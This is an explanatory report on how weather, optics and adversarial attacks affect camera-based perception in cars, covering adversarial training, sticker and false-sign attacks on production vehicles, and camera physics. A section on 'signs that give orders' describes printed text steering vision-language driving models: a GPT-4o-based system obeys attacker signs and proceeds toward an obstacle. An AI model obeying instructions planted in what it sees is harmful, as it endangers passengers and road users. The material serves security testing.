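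Attackers also adapt. A manufacturer usually sells a car before attackers choose their images, so it can't collect those images and train on them beforehand, and attackers can study the car for years. They can also use any fixed list of test images to learn which weaknesses the manufacturer has already looked for. Several published methods for detecting adversarial images failed once other researchers designed attacks to evade them.

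Whether adversarial training is worth its cost depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose a share $p$ of the images come from an attacker. Let $a_o$ and $a_r$ be the accuracy of the ordinary and the robust model on unaltered images, and let $b_o$ and $b_r$ be their accuracy under attack. The two models make equally many errors when

$$(1-p)\,a_o+p\,b_o=(1-p)\,a_r+p\,b_r$$

If the ordinary model gets nothing right under attack, the ImageNet figures in the table give a threshold of $p=12.2/(12.2+62.1)$, or about 16%. Using the average loss for models of the same design, 8.5 points, lowers the threshold to about 12%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar analysis of another pair of models, with a threshold of 7.1%.

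The crash records contain no evidence that attackers supply one in eight of the images any car processes. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker could wait until an error would kill someone. Even so, the ordinary errors would occur on every journey, so the case for adversarial training in a car would be much stronger if it also helped in natural conditions.

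### From pixel attacks to noise

For one natural condition, it does help. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed that errors in random noise and errors under attack are closely related. They began with a linear model, in which a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy images that the model gets wrong. The straight-line distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

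$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma=0.1$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy version lies $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$ away. Noise that causes an error only once in 100 tries therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the original.

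Real networks have curved boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on several image classifiers, the results for most images were close to the linear prediction. A theorem also guarantees that, for a boundary of any shape, at least half of the noisy images lie within $d$ of an error.

Under this limit, a model would have to cut its error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10 million to raise the median distance from 0.23 to 0.5 at the same noise level. Random testing would need many millions of images to confirm such a rate, but a pixel attack can search for nearby errors directly. This makes it a quick way to probe for rare errors in noise, which is relevant to deployed systems because every camera has sensor noise.

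The relationship also provides a simple check on a supplier's claims. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that only spoiled the gradient and found that none of them reduced errors in noise. They found one exception, an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits that resisted small attacks but was no better in noise.

### Why the benefit stops at fog

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made an image classifier less accurate in severe fog and at low contrast. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary model classified 85.7% correctly and an adversarially trained one 55.3%. The adversarially trained model still had the higher average accuracy across all the corruptions, because its gains on noise and blur outweighed these losses. A buyer who looked only at the average would therefore have chosen the model that was worse in fog.

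*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this by splitting an image into waves. High-frequency waves carry fine detail, such as edges and texture, and low-frequency waves carry the broad pattern of light and dark. Ordinary networks rely partly on fine detail that people barely notice. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on this detail and more on the broad pattern. That helps with noise and blur, which mostly disturb fine detail, but not with fog and low contrast, which disturb the broad pattern.

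They tested the explanation by adding noise of a fixed strength at chosen frequencies. With noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. At high frequencies, the adversarially trained model did far better.

Yin and colleagues found a limit to their own explanation. Training a model on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog made it less accurate in fog, when it should have helped if frequency were all that mattered. Accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3% in the most severe fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest. Training on a varied set of image changes worked better and improved results on nearly all the corruptions.

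These experiments used software-generated fog and tiny images, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a car would perform. But the direction of the effect suggests that a manufacturer that adopted adversarial training for security could make its vision system less reliable in fog, which is among the conditions in NHTSA's Tesla investigation. The manufacturer should repeat its fog and low-contrast tests after any such change.

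### A limit that depends on direction

One way to repair the pixel test is to change what it permits. A norm measures only the size of a change, so a small limit leaves out heavy noise that any person could see through, while a large one lets in changes that turn the picture into something else. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure called projected displacement, which also depends on where the change is heading:

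$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde{x}-x}{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ ranges over reference images with other labels, 50 from each class, and $u$ is the direction from the image $x$ to $\tilde{x}$. $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far the change $\delta$ moves the image in that direction. With the default $\beta=1/2$, a change that moves the image halfway to a reference image scores at least 1, and a change that moves it away from all of them scores 0.

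In one example, four edits to a photograph of a rose hip all have the same largest pixel change, 240/255. Altered colour saturation scores 0.38, random noise 0.82, motion blur 1.30, and an edit that turns the rose hip into a different object 3.16. The order is sensible, but the blurred picture exceeds the method's suggested threshold of 1 even though it still shows a rose hip.

The choice of limit can change how models rank. Muthukumar and colleagues re-scored six leaderboard models at 16/255, allowing only changes within both the old limit and a new one. The best model's score rose from 25% to 32%. Another model rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking one that rose from 5% to 13%. No score could have fallen, because adding a limit could only reduce the changes allowed. The new scores may also be too high, because the test used a standard attack and trimmed its changes afterwards to fit the new limit.

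A more serious drawback for driving is that the measure rates severe weather as a high threat, because thick fog or snow removes much of the image. A tester who used only low-threat changes would miss some of the conditions in which a braking system most needs testing.

### Searching the weather instead of the pixels

The other fix is to search for the worst physical conditions instead of the worst pixel changes. This search produces a scene that an engineer can try to reproduce on a test track.

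Varying the sun's height and bearing at the spacing described earlier takes 684 images per scene. Adding ten fog densities raises that to 6,840, and adding ten pedestrian positions raises it to 68,400. With more than a few parameters, a tester needs a method that concentrates on the combinations most likely to cause failures.

Following the gradient is the fastest method, but it requires a renderer that supplies gradients, like the one Liu and colleagues built. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), Unreal Engine, a game engine that produces realistic scenes, cannot supply these gradients, while renderers that can, such as Mitsuba and PyTorch3D, do not support complex weather. *UNDREAM* (Phute, 2025) connects the two kinds of software, so a researcher can optimise an object's surface inside a realistic scene while controlling the weather, lighting and camera angle.

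Both tools were built to study attackers, so the search adjusts the object's surface and the researcher sets the weather. A tester looking for natural failures needs to keep the pedestrian or car ordinary and search over the weather instead. That search does not always require gradients. The simulated braking tests by Dreossi and colleagues varied only three quantities and showed that a misclassification could cause a crash from 40 metres away but not from 45.

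A boundary in metres is more useful to an engineer than a robust accuracy of 62% at 4/255, because the engineer can check it on a track and compare it with the distances at which the car meets obstacles in use. If a search over sunlight conditions found that a detector missed pedestrians whenever the sun was less than 10 degrees above the horizon and almost straight ahead, the manufacturer could use a map and a calendar to work out how many hours a year its cars would spend in that light.

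## Do stickers and other physical attacks work on production cars?

A physical attack misleads a car's camera by changing the scene in front of it, for example with a sticker on a road sign, a printed poster or a projected pattern. Physical attacks avoid the main objection to editing the camera's pixels, which is that the attacker would need access to the car's electronics. But the altered object has to fool the car's software through a real lens while the car is moving, and the attacker usually can't inspect that software. Researchers have tried most published attacks only on research models.

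### Why the real world is harder

A sticker has to work across a long series of images, because the sign grows as the car approaches and the viewing angle changes, whereas an attacker who edits a file controls every pixel of one fixed image. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and sunlight, shade and the camera's settings further alter the colours in the image. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested an infrared display in front of traffic signs and found that the camera captured the red of a real stop sign differently from the simulation. The paper gives this as a major reason why one classifier's results varied with distance.

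Darkness can also weaken an attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern meant to make detectors report a stop sign where there was none. It worked in 85.4% of video frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night.

A pattern developed on a substitute model, called a surrogate, may also fail on the car's own model. In simulated tests by Ma and colleagues, an older pattern worked on 98.6% of images with the detector used to create it, but on only 0.5% to 20.4% with seven other detectors.

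Papers also use the word "physical" for tests that are very different from driving a production car. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports attacks printed on A4 paper, which is much smaller than a real sign. *PaniCar* (2025) examined how flashing emergency lights affect object detection in video from a Tesla Model 3 and other vehicle cameras, but it used research detectors rather than the cars' own software.

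### From altered stop signs to projected light

In 2017, researchers printed whole stop signs with altered surfaces, and detectors failed to recognise the signs. Others then caused similar errors with stickers covering part of a real sign, and with posters that detectors wrongly identified as signs. Later attacks used light, which leaves no mark on the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks with projectors, lasers and shadows.

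These demonstrations drew wide press coverage but provided little evidence about cars on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier works that used stickers or posters to hide signs or create false ones. Only two included a test on a production vehicle, and each tested a single car model.

### Stickers on four production cars

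Wang and colleagues tested four recent cars, which they borrowed or rented, from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

The tests covered only hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to keep the car from recognising it. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which gave five pairs of car and sign.

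The team chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. They made each attack with two surrogate models, which brought the total to 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to react to it. The table shows how many of each attack's two versions worked.

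| Attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, while the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6%. Both hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. FTE had the best published transfer rate and had worked on one production car in its original paper, but it failed every time in these tests.

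The two percentages measure different things. Earlier papers generally counted the share of video frames in which an attack worked, whereas Wang and colleagues counted complete drives past the sign. An attack that hid a sign in half the frames would score 50% by the older measure but could fail on every drive.

Three runs are also very few. By a standard binomial calculation at 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as low as 37% after three successes in three runs, and as high as 63% after three failures. Wang and colleagues reply that each drive gives the software many chances to detect the sign, and that their results never varied between runs. The overall rate is more reliable than any single cell of the table.

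The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts the sales of all five candidate brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Memory of sign positions

To find out why, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. For example, a speed limit appeared on the display just as the car passed the empty spot. Object tracking typically keeps a lost detection for no more than three seconds, so the researchers inferred that the software stores a sign's type and position until the car has passed it, a design they call spatial memorization.

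If they are right, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the software could detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. A false sign needs to work only once. Suppose the car has 20 such moments on its approach. A sticker hides a real sign with 90% probability at each moment, and a poster passes for a sign with 10% probability at each moment. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

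$$P_{\text{hide}}=0.9^{20}\approx 12\%,\qquad P_{\text{false}}=1-(1-0.1)^{20}\approx 88\%$$

So the attack that looks nine times weaker in single images is about seven times more likely to succeed on the car.

This simplification assumes that detections are independent. But successive images of the same sticker look much alike, so a sticker that works in one will probably work in the next. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chances would go back to 90% and 10%. Real cars should fall between these two cases.

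Wang and colleagues built a more detailed version that allows success to vary with distance. They divide the detection distance $d$ into $n$ equal stretches and calculate

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-g_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

SysHA estimates the success of a hiding attack on the whole system, and SysAA does the same for a false sign. Here $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the real sign stays hidden, and $g_i$ is the share in which the false sign appears. The car's speed is $v$, and $t is the shortest time it needs to store a sign, so $d/(vt)$ is the number of detection moments. With 20 moments and the same success rate at every distance, the formulas give the 12% and 88% above. They make the same independence assumption.

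The researchers applied the formulas to attacks printed and filmed outdoors, using speeds of 25 to 35 mph. FTE hid a stop sign from the detector it was made for in an average of 47.5% of frames. But it worked in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, where the car would have a clear view of the sign, and its SysHA was 5.2%. On six other detectors, the three hiding attacks hid the sign in an average of 39.1% of frames, but their SysHA was 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars. On those six detectors, the estimates for SIB were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating a false one.

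*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) warns that a vision error in an autonomous system rarely stays isolated, because planning and control depend on the vision output. Remembering previously detected signs makes up for missed detections but also prolongs the effect of false ones.

However, memory cannot explain all the results. Car 1 showed no sign of memory but still resisted all six stop sign attacks tried on it. Car 2 was the only car on which any attack worked, even though it had memory. The differences between cars must come from something else, such as the models they use.

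The slow speed may also have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. If a car needs one second to store a sign and can detect it from 30 metres, it has about 13 chances to store it at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. Again assuming independence, a sticker that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on about 25% of approaches at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph.

### False signs and false distances

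UC Irvine (2025), the team's university, claimed more in its announcement of the study than the tests on production cars showed. It said that attacks could make some vehicles detect nonexistent signs, and quoted Wang as saying that faking a stop sign was "much easier than we expected". On the four cars, the team had tried only attacks that hide real signs. Its evidence about false signs came from research models and the formulas.

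Ma and colleagues, including two members of that team, have since tested false signs on two production cars from leading brands. They drove past printed patterns on a sunny afternoon, ten times per scenario, with the pattern either straight ahead or at the side. Between runs they moved the car away to clear its memory. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs.

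This result fits the prediction that making a system detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the attack was also newer and performed better on research models. An attack only had to make a symbol appear on the display to count as successful. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection failed to change the behaviour of a complete driving system.

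Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where the car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for three older patterns. The older patterns fooled the detector only at short range, when a detection came too late to affect the car's decision.

People might notice the pattern too. In a survey of 121 volunteers, 21% thought the new pattern was a real sign, and 41% thought it looked like something they might see in daily life.

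Attackers can also target a car's estimate of distance. Stereo systems estimate distance by comparing the views of two cameras, and repeated patterns can make them match the wrong parts of the two images. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be enough closer than it was to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

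### Signs that give orders

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The research system DriveLM, for example, prompts such a model with a series of questions about the scene before choosing an action. Because the model can read, an attacker can try to influence it with written words.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) added misleading signs to street images they had not used to design the signs. DriveLM running on GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 82% of cases with a sign and 2% without one. On a smaller model, InternVL, it did so in 51% of cases with a sign and 33% without one. Many of the apparently successful attacks on InternVL were therefore ordinary errors, and a tester who did not measure the error rate without a sign would have overestimated the threat.

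The researchers also placed printed signs in front of a small robot car that should have stopped for an obstacle. GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17%, 54% and 42%. One GPT-4o answer mentioned the risk of a collision but still followed the sign. The wording of the signs affected the results more than their appearance, and signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on DriveLM.

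These were indoor tests at short range. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a similar attack remained effective at different viewing angles but weakened as the distance increased from 1 to 5 metres, because the letters became too small in the image. A car at 30 mph covers 5 metres in less than 0.4 seconds, so an attacker on a real road would need much larger text.

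Small robots can also be unreliable before anyone attacks them. The two robots tested in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) completed only 72% of their driving tasks without an attack. After an attack with a printed patch, one robot passed a stop sign and the other hit an obstacle.

A manufacturer can't solve the problem by making the model ignore all text, because a safe system has to work out which words apply to it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two examples of a model getting this wrong in edited street scenes. The model turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT", although it had been told to drive ahead. It also obeyed an instruction to drive forward despite a genuine "Road Closed" sign.

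Mobileye told Ismail, for *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), that such an attack would matter only if a car relied on a single vision-language-action model for both sensing and control. Mobileye says its own systems combine several models with separate safety checks. The company has a commercial interest in saying this, but an unnamed source at a self-driving company also told Ismail that vision-language models had not yet controlled a production car on their own. That was in February 2026, and a software update could change it.

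### Rare on average, reliable on one car

Judging by the study of four cars, a randomly chosen published sticker will probably not hide a sign from a randomly chosen car. But Car 2 missed a stop sign in six out of six runs with two cheap stickers, and the average result across other companies' cars does not make Car 2 any safer.

An attacker would choose a combination deliberately. Someone with access to Car 2 could try all six stop-sign stickers and keep one of the two that worked. Wang and colleagues needed just over two hours to test all the signs on each car, and Wang says anyone with free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer can make the stickers. For a manufacturer, the more useful figure is that one of the five car-and-sign pairs had a reliable weakness.

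The attacker usually can't choose which cars pass a sign, though. In mixed traffic, a sticker that works on one model will have no effect on most vehicles, and many drivers will see the sign for themselves. The risk is higher for a fleet of identical robotaxis, because one successful sticker could affect every car on the route with no driver to correct the error.

Ordinary errors with signs may be a more urgent problem than attacks. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests without an attacker, run in Belgium by the road safety group Johanna.be. Tesla's Full Self-Driving displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones, although it had correctly identified the sign moments earlier. The software would have passed a test that checked only whether it could read the sign.

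### Which physical attacks to test

False signs should be tested first on any car that slows or stops in response to signs. They have worked on production cars, and a brief mistake can persist if the car remembers the sign. The test should record what the car does as well as what it displays. If the car only shows the speed limit to the driver, the same failure is less dangerous and can be tested later.

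For hidden signs, a manufacturer can begin with faded, scratched and dirty ones, which cars will encounter even without an attack. In *Worn traffic signs pose risks for vision-based driving systems*, IMV Europe reports a SeoulTech study suggesting that natural wear could also fool sign recognition. It also makes sense to test sticker attacks from published research if the car stops for signs automatically, and especially if it has no driver. These tests should be run at the road's normal speed, since a slow approach gives the car more chances to detect the sign.

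If the car uses stereo cameras, the test plan should include repeated patterns, and fences or striped barriers are good first examples to test. The plan should also include misleading text once a vision-language model can influence steering or braking. The test set needs both genuine and deceptive notices, because otherwise a model could pass by ignoring all text.

Manufacturers can usually test for projector, laser and infrared attacks later, because the attacker has to bring equipment to the road. These attacks deserve more attention for robotaxis on fixed routes. The display in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* had no harmful effect until the attacker switched on its lights, so a daytime inspection of the sign might not reveal the attack. Before testing infrared attacks, a manufacturer can check whether its camera records infrared light.

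Any of these results may change when the manufacturer replaces the vision model, so testers have to repeat the tests with each major update. Three runs are too few to conclude that a car passes. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 10% of the time, a tester needs 29 drives in a row in which the attack fails. Wang and colleagues took about three minutes per drive, so 29 drives would take roughly an hour and a half for each sticker.

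## How do light, weather and the lens change what a camera records?

Low sun, fog and a wet windscreen can alter an image without an attacker placing a sticker or aiming a projector. They act at different points between the light source and the stored pixel. Knowing the mechanism at each point helps a tester measure severity in physical units and notice when two conditions that look different damage the image in the same way.

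### A matrix of causes and mechanisms

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) contains a matrix of camera disturbances. The rows list causes, such as late afternoon sun, and the columns list mechanisms, grouped into the optics, the image sensor, image processing and the recognition software. Marks in the cells grade the effect as small, medium or large. The table below gives the strongest mark for a selection of causes.

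| Where the change begins | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Weak light at night | Large |
| Light source | Bright sun and deep shade together | Medium |
| Light source | Low sun or oncoming headlights | Medium |
| Light source | Flickering LED road sign | Large |
| Light source | Flickering LED traffic light | Medium |
| Air | Rain, snow or fog in front of the target | Large |
| Windscreen | Water drops that bend light | Large |
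| Lens | Internal reflections from a very bright source | Large |
| Lens | Darkening towards the edge of the image | Medium |
| Car's motion | Turning, especially at a junction | Large |
| Car's motion | Driving fast in a straight line | Small |

These marks are grades rather than measured detection rates, so they are better for finding gaps in a test plan than for ranking conditions. For example, low sun gets a medium mark as backlight, but it can also cause reflections inside the lens, which get a large mark.

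The framework treats causes in the same column as interchangeable because they share a physical mechanism. A tester can pick whichever is easiest to reproduce, as long as it is at least as severe as anything in the operational design domain. For example, fog and falling snow both scatter light in the air, so a fog chamber could cover that mechanism for both, though not the effect of snow lying on the lane markings.

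### Fog, rain and snow in the air

Fog removes some of the light travelling from a pedestrian to the camera, and it scatters other light into the same path. The framework describes this with Koschmieder's formula:

$$L=L_0\,e^{-\beta d}+L_f\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

$L$ is the luminance (the brightness of a surface as seen from one direction) that reaches the camera, and $L_0$ is the pedestrian's luminance without fog. $L_f$ is the luminance of the fog, $d$ is the distance in metres, and $\beta$ says how quickly the fog weakens light per metre. (The framework writes $\sigma$ for $\beta$.)

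Now consider a pedestrian standing just in front of a wall. The fog adds the same amount of light to both, so the difference between them shrinks by the factor

$$C=e^{-\beta d}$$

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a light beam remains, which gives $V\approx 3.0/\beta$. With 100 metres of visibility, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre, and 22% of the contrast remains at 50 metres. If the pedestrian and the wall differ by 40 of the 256 brightness steps in clear air, they differ by about 9 in this fog.

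Some sources use a threshold of 2% instead of 5%, which would put the same fog's visibility at 131 metres, so a test report should state the threshold. *Foggy Cityscapes*, a widely used set of street photographs with fog added by software, has three fog levels, with $\beta$ values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives the matching visibilities as 600, 300 and 150 metres, which fits the 5% threshold. Even the densest level therefore does not test a detector at 100-metre visibility.

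Rain and snow also blur outlines. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association found no equation for this blur in the literature, so it describes it with the same parameters it uses for contrast (luminance, visibility and distance). It distinguishes between fog that fills the whole view, patches around a target, and spray along a lane. Patches could be harder to detect automatically, since most of the image still looks clear. In the association's worst case, targets are the same colour as their background, such as grey on asphalt or white on snow.

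Fog has harmed model performance surprisingly little in tests on real photographs. Brödermann (2024), in *MUSES*, trained a model on driving scenes from all kinds of weather and measured its panoptic quality, a score out of 100 for labelling every pixel and separating individual objects. The camera-only model scored 48.8 in clear weather, 46.5 in fog, 45.4 in rain and 42.2 in snow. Darkness accounts for part of these small gaps, because night scenes make up a third of the clear set but 43% of each weather set.

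The labels may explain some of the mildness, because people label these photographs and can't label a car that fog has hidden. Brödermann's annotators labelled each camera image alone, then again with help from other sensors and a picture of the same place in good conditions. The fuller labels contained about 1.5 times as many objects, and a model that scored 58.0 against the camera-only labels scored 46.9 against the fuller ones. The extra help added most in fog and at night. A dataset labelled from camera images alone tends to understate the danger of fog, because objects that fog hides completely never count as misses.

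### Windscreen, water and lens

Even a clean lens spreads the light from each point in the scene over a small patch of the sensor. *Learning to Sense for Driving* (2025) models the result as

$$I(p)=\sum_{q}x(q)\,\mathrm{PSF}(p-q)$$

where $x$ is the ideal image, $I$ is the recorded one, and the point spread function (PSF) says how much of the light meant for pixel $q$ lands on pixel $p$. Poor focus, lens aberrations and a curved windscreen all widen or distort this patch.

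*Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) describes windscreen aberrations as a mixture of distortion and blur, and reports that segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is especially sensitive to blur. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) replaced the plain round blur of earlier benchmarks with blur shapes calculated from real optics, and found that some image classifiers handled them better than others. A tester who uses only round blur could therefore choose the wrong model for a particular lens.

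A surface in front of a camera can look clear and still impair detection. For *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study NHTSA commissioned, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) placed treated acrylic panels in front of a widely used automotive camera and drove behind and towards another car. The camera's maximum detection range stayed about the same with tinted and sandblasted panels, but a thin layer of sealant that looked fairly clear to the eye cut it sharply in one high-speed manoeuvre. With shellac, a varnish, the camera failed to report the other car at all in nine trials.

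Stowe and colleagues distinguish attenuation, which removes light, from refraction, which bends it. The camera performed much better with attenuation than with refraction, at least over the levels they tested. Even when its range was unchanged, its estimate of the car's position could still be less accurate. A garage that checks only how much light a replacement windscreen lets through would miss refraction, the more serious fault.

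Water drops also bend light. Each drop acts as a small lens and blurs the view behind it, as *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) showed by spraying a windscreen. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) report one experiment with an exposed camera on the outside of a research vehicle, in which rain reduced pedestrian detection from 100% of frames to 8.3%. Blowing air across the lens raised it to 41.6%. The test was small and used an old, lightweight detector. The result is more relevant to reversing and side cameras, which usually have no wiper, than to forward-facing car cameras, most of which sit behind one.

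Flare comes from light that scatters or reflects inside the lens. It adds light to both a pedestrian and the background. Unlike fog, this leaves the difference in their brightness intact, but it lowers their relative contrast and can push pixels to their maximum value. *FlareX* (2025) gives examples in which a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles because of flare, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

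Emergency lights produce flare that changes from frame to frame. For *PaniCar*, researchers used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with flashing red and blue lights. Research detectors identified the car with over 90% confidence when the lights were off, but the confidence of three of them repeatedly fell below 40% when the lights were on. In one frame, the confidence of a detector called SSD was only 3%. The effect appeared mainly in the dark. Software that removes flare made the pictures look better but did not improve detection much. NHTSA told the researchers it knew of some driver assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights.

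### Exposure time: blur, noise and flicker

The sensor collects light for a few milliseconds per frame. If an object moves across the view during that time, its image smears over

$$b=\frac{f\,v\,t}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $v$ is the sideways speed relative to the camera, $t$ is the exposure time and $d$ is the distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a speed of 10 metres per second, an exposure of 10 milliseconds and a distance of 20 metres, the blur is 10 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers 50 pixels at that distance.

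Pedestrians' own movement rarely causes that much blur. Walking at 1.5 metres per second produces 1.5 pixels. The car's turning is a bigger problem, because rotation sweeps the whole scene across the sensor. The blur is then $b=f\omega t$, where $\omega$ is the turning rate in radians per second, and does not depend on distance. A car turning at 30 degrees per second would blur everything by about 10 pixels, including a pedestrian crossing the side road. This fits the matrix, where turning has a large mark and fast straight driving has a small one.

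Darkness makes the choice of exposure time harder. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that a pixel detects varies randomly even when the scene doesn't change. If a pixel detects $N$ photons on average, and reading it out adds noise equivalent to $r$ photons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{N}{\sqrt{N+r^2}}$$

In daylight, with 10,000 photons and $r=5$, the noise is about 1% of the signal. At night, with 100 photons, it is about 11%. Exposing for four times as long cuts that to about 5%, but also makes the blur four times as long. The camera can instead raise the gain, but gain multiplies the signal after detection, so it amplifies the photon noise too.

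Production cameras also perform worse in the dark. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has added "robustness layers" to its 2026 tests, which vary conditions such as lighting, clutter and the target's path. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* (Perez, Aparicio and colleagues) tests the layers that a proving ground can reproduce, using a production radar and an automotive camera with built-in vision software. Night affected the camera most, reducing its detection rate and its accuracy on distance and speed, but had no significant effect on the radar. The tests did not include weather or glare.

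Other sensors can make up for much of the loss. Brödermann's camera-only model scored 49.4 by day and 39.4 at night. Adding radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and an event camera (which records changes in brightness) raised the night score to 49.7.

Short exposures have a drawback of their own. Many LED signs and traffic lights switch on and off too fast for people to notice. Suppose an LED flashes with period $T$ and is lit for a share $D$ of it. If the exposure $t$ is shorter than the dark part of the cycle, the chance that a frame records no light from the LED is

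$$P_{\text{dark}}=1-D-\frac{t}{T}$$

A sign that flashes 60 times a second and is lit half the time has a 44% chance of looking dark in a frame with a 1-millisecond exposure. A camera running at exactly 30 frames per second would take each picture at the same point in the sign's cycle, so a sign that looked dark in one frame would also look dark in the next. Flicker is mainly a daytime problem because bright scenes need short exposures, so a test that used only dim light could miss it.

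### Saturation and automatic exposure

A pixel can hold only a limited value. The framework multiplies luminance by exposure time, gain and several fixed properties of the camera. With the fixed properties collected into one constant $k$ and the upper limit written out, the formula becomes

$$p=\min\left(p_{\max},\;k\,G\,t\,L\right),\qquad L_{\text{sat}}=\frac{p_{\max}}{k\,G\,t}$$

where $p$ is the pixel value, $G$ is the gain, and $L_{\text{sat}}$ is the luminance above which every surface looks equally white. Doubling the exposure halves $L_{\text{sat}}$. The dynamic range is the ratio of $L_{\text{sat}}$ to the darkest luminance that stands out from the noise, usually in decibels:

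$$\mathrm{DR}=20\log_{10}\frac{L_{\text{sat}}}{L_{\min}}$$

A camera with a dynamic range of 120 decibels can record a scene whose brightest parts are a million times as bright as its darkest. Some cameras widen their range by merging long and short exposures, but pulsed light can interfere with the merging. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) reports that, in trials with a parked car, a pulsed light three metres from a driver assistance camera produced glare and a dark band across the picture.

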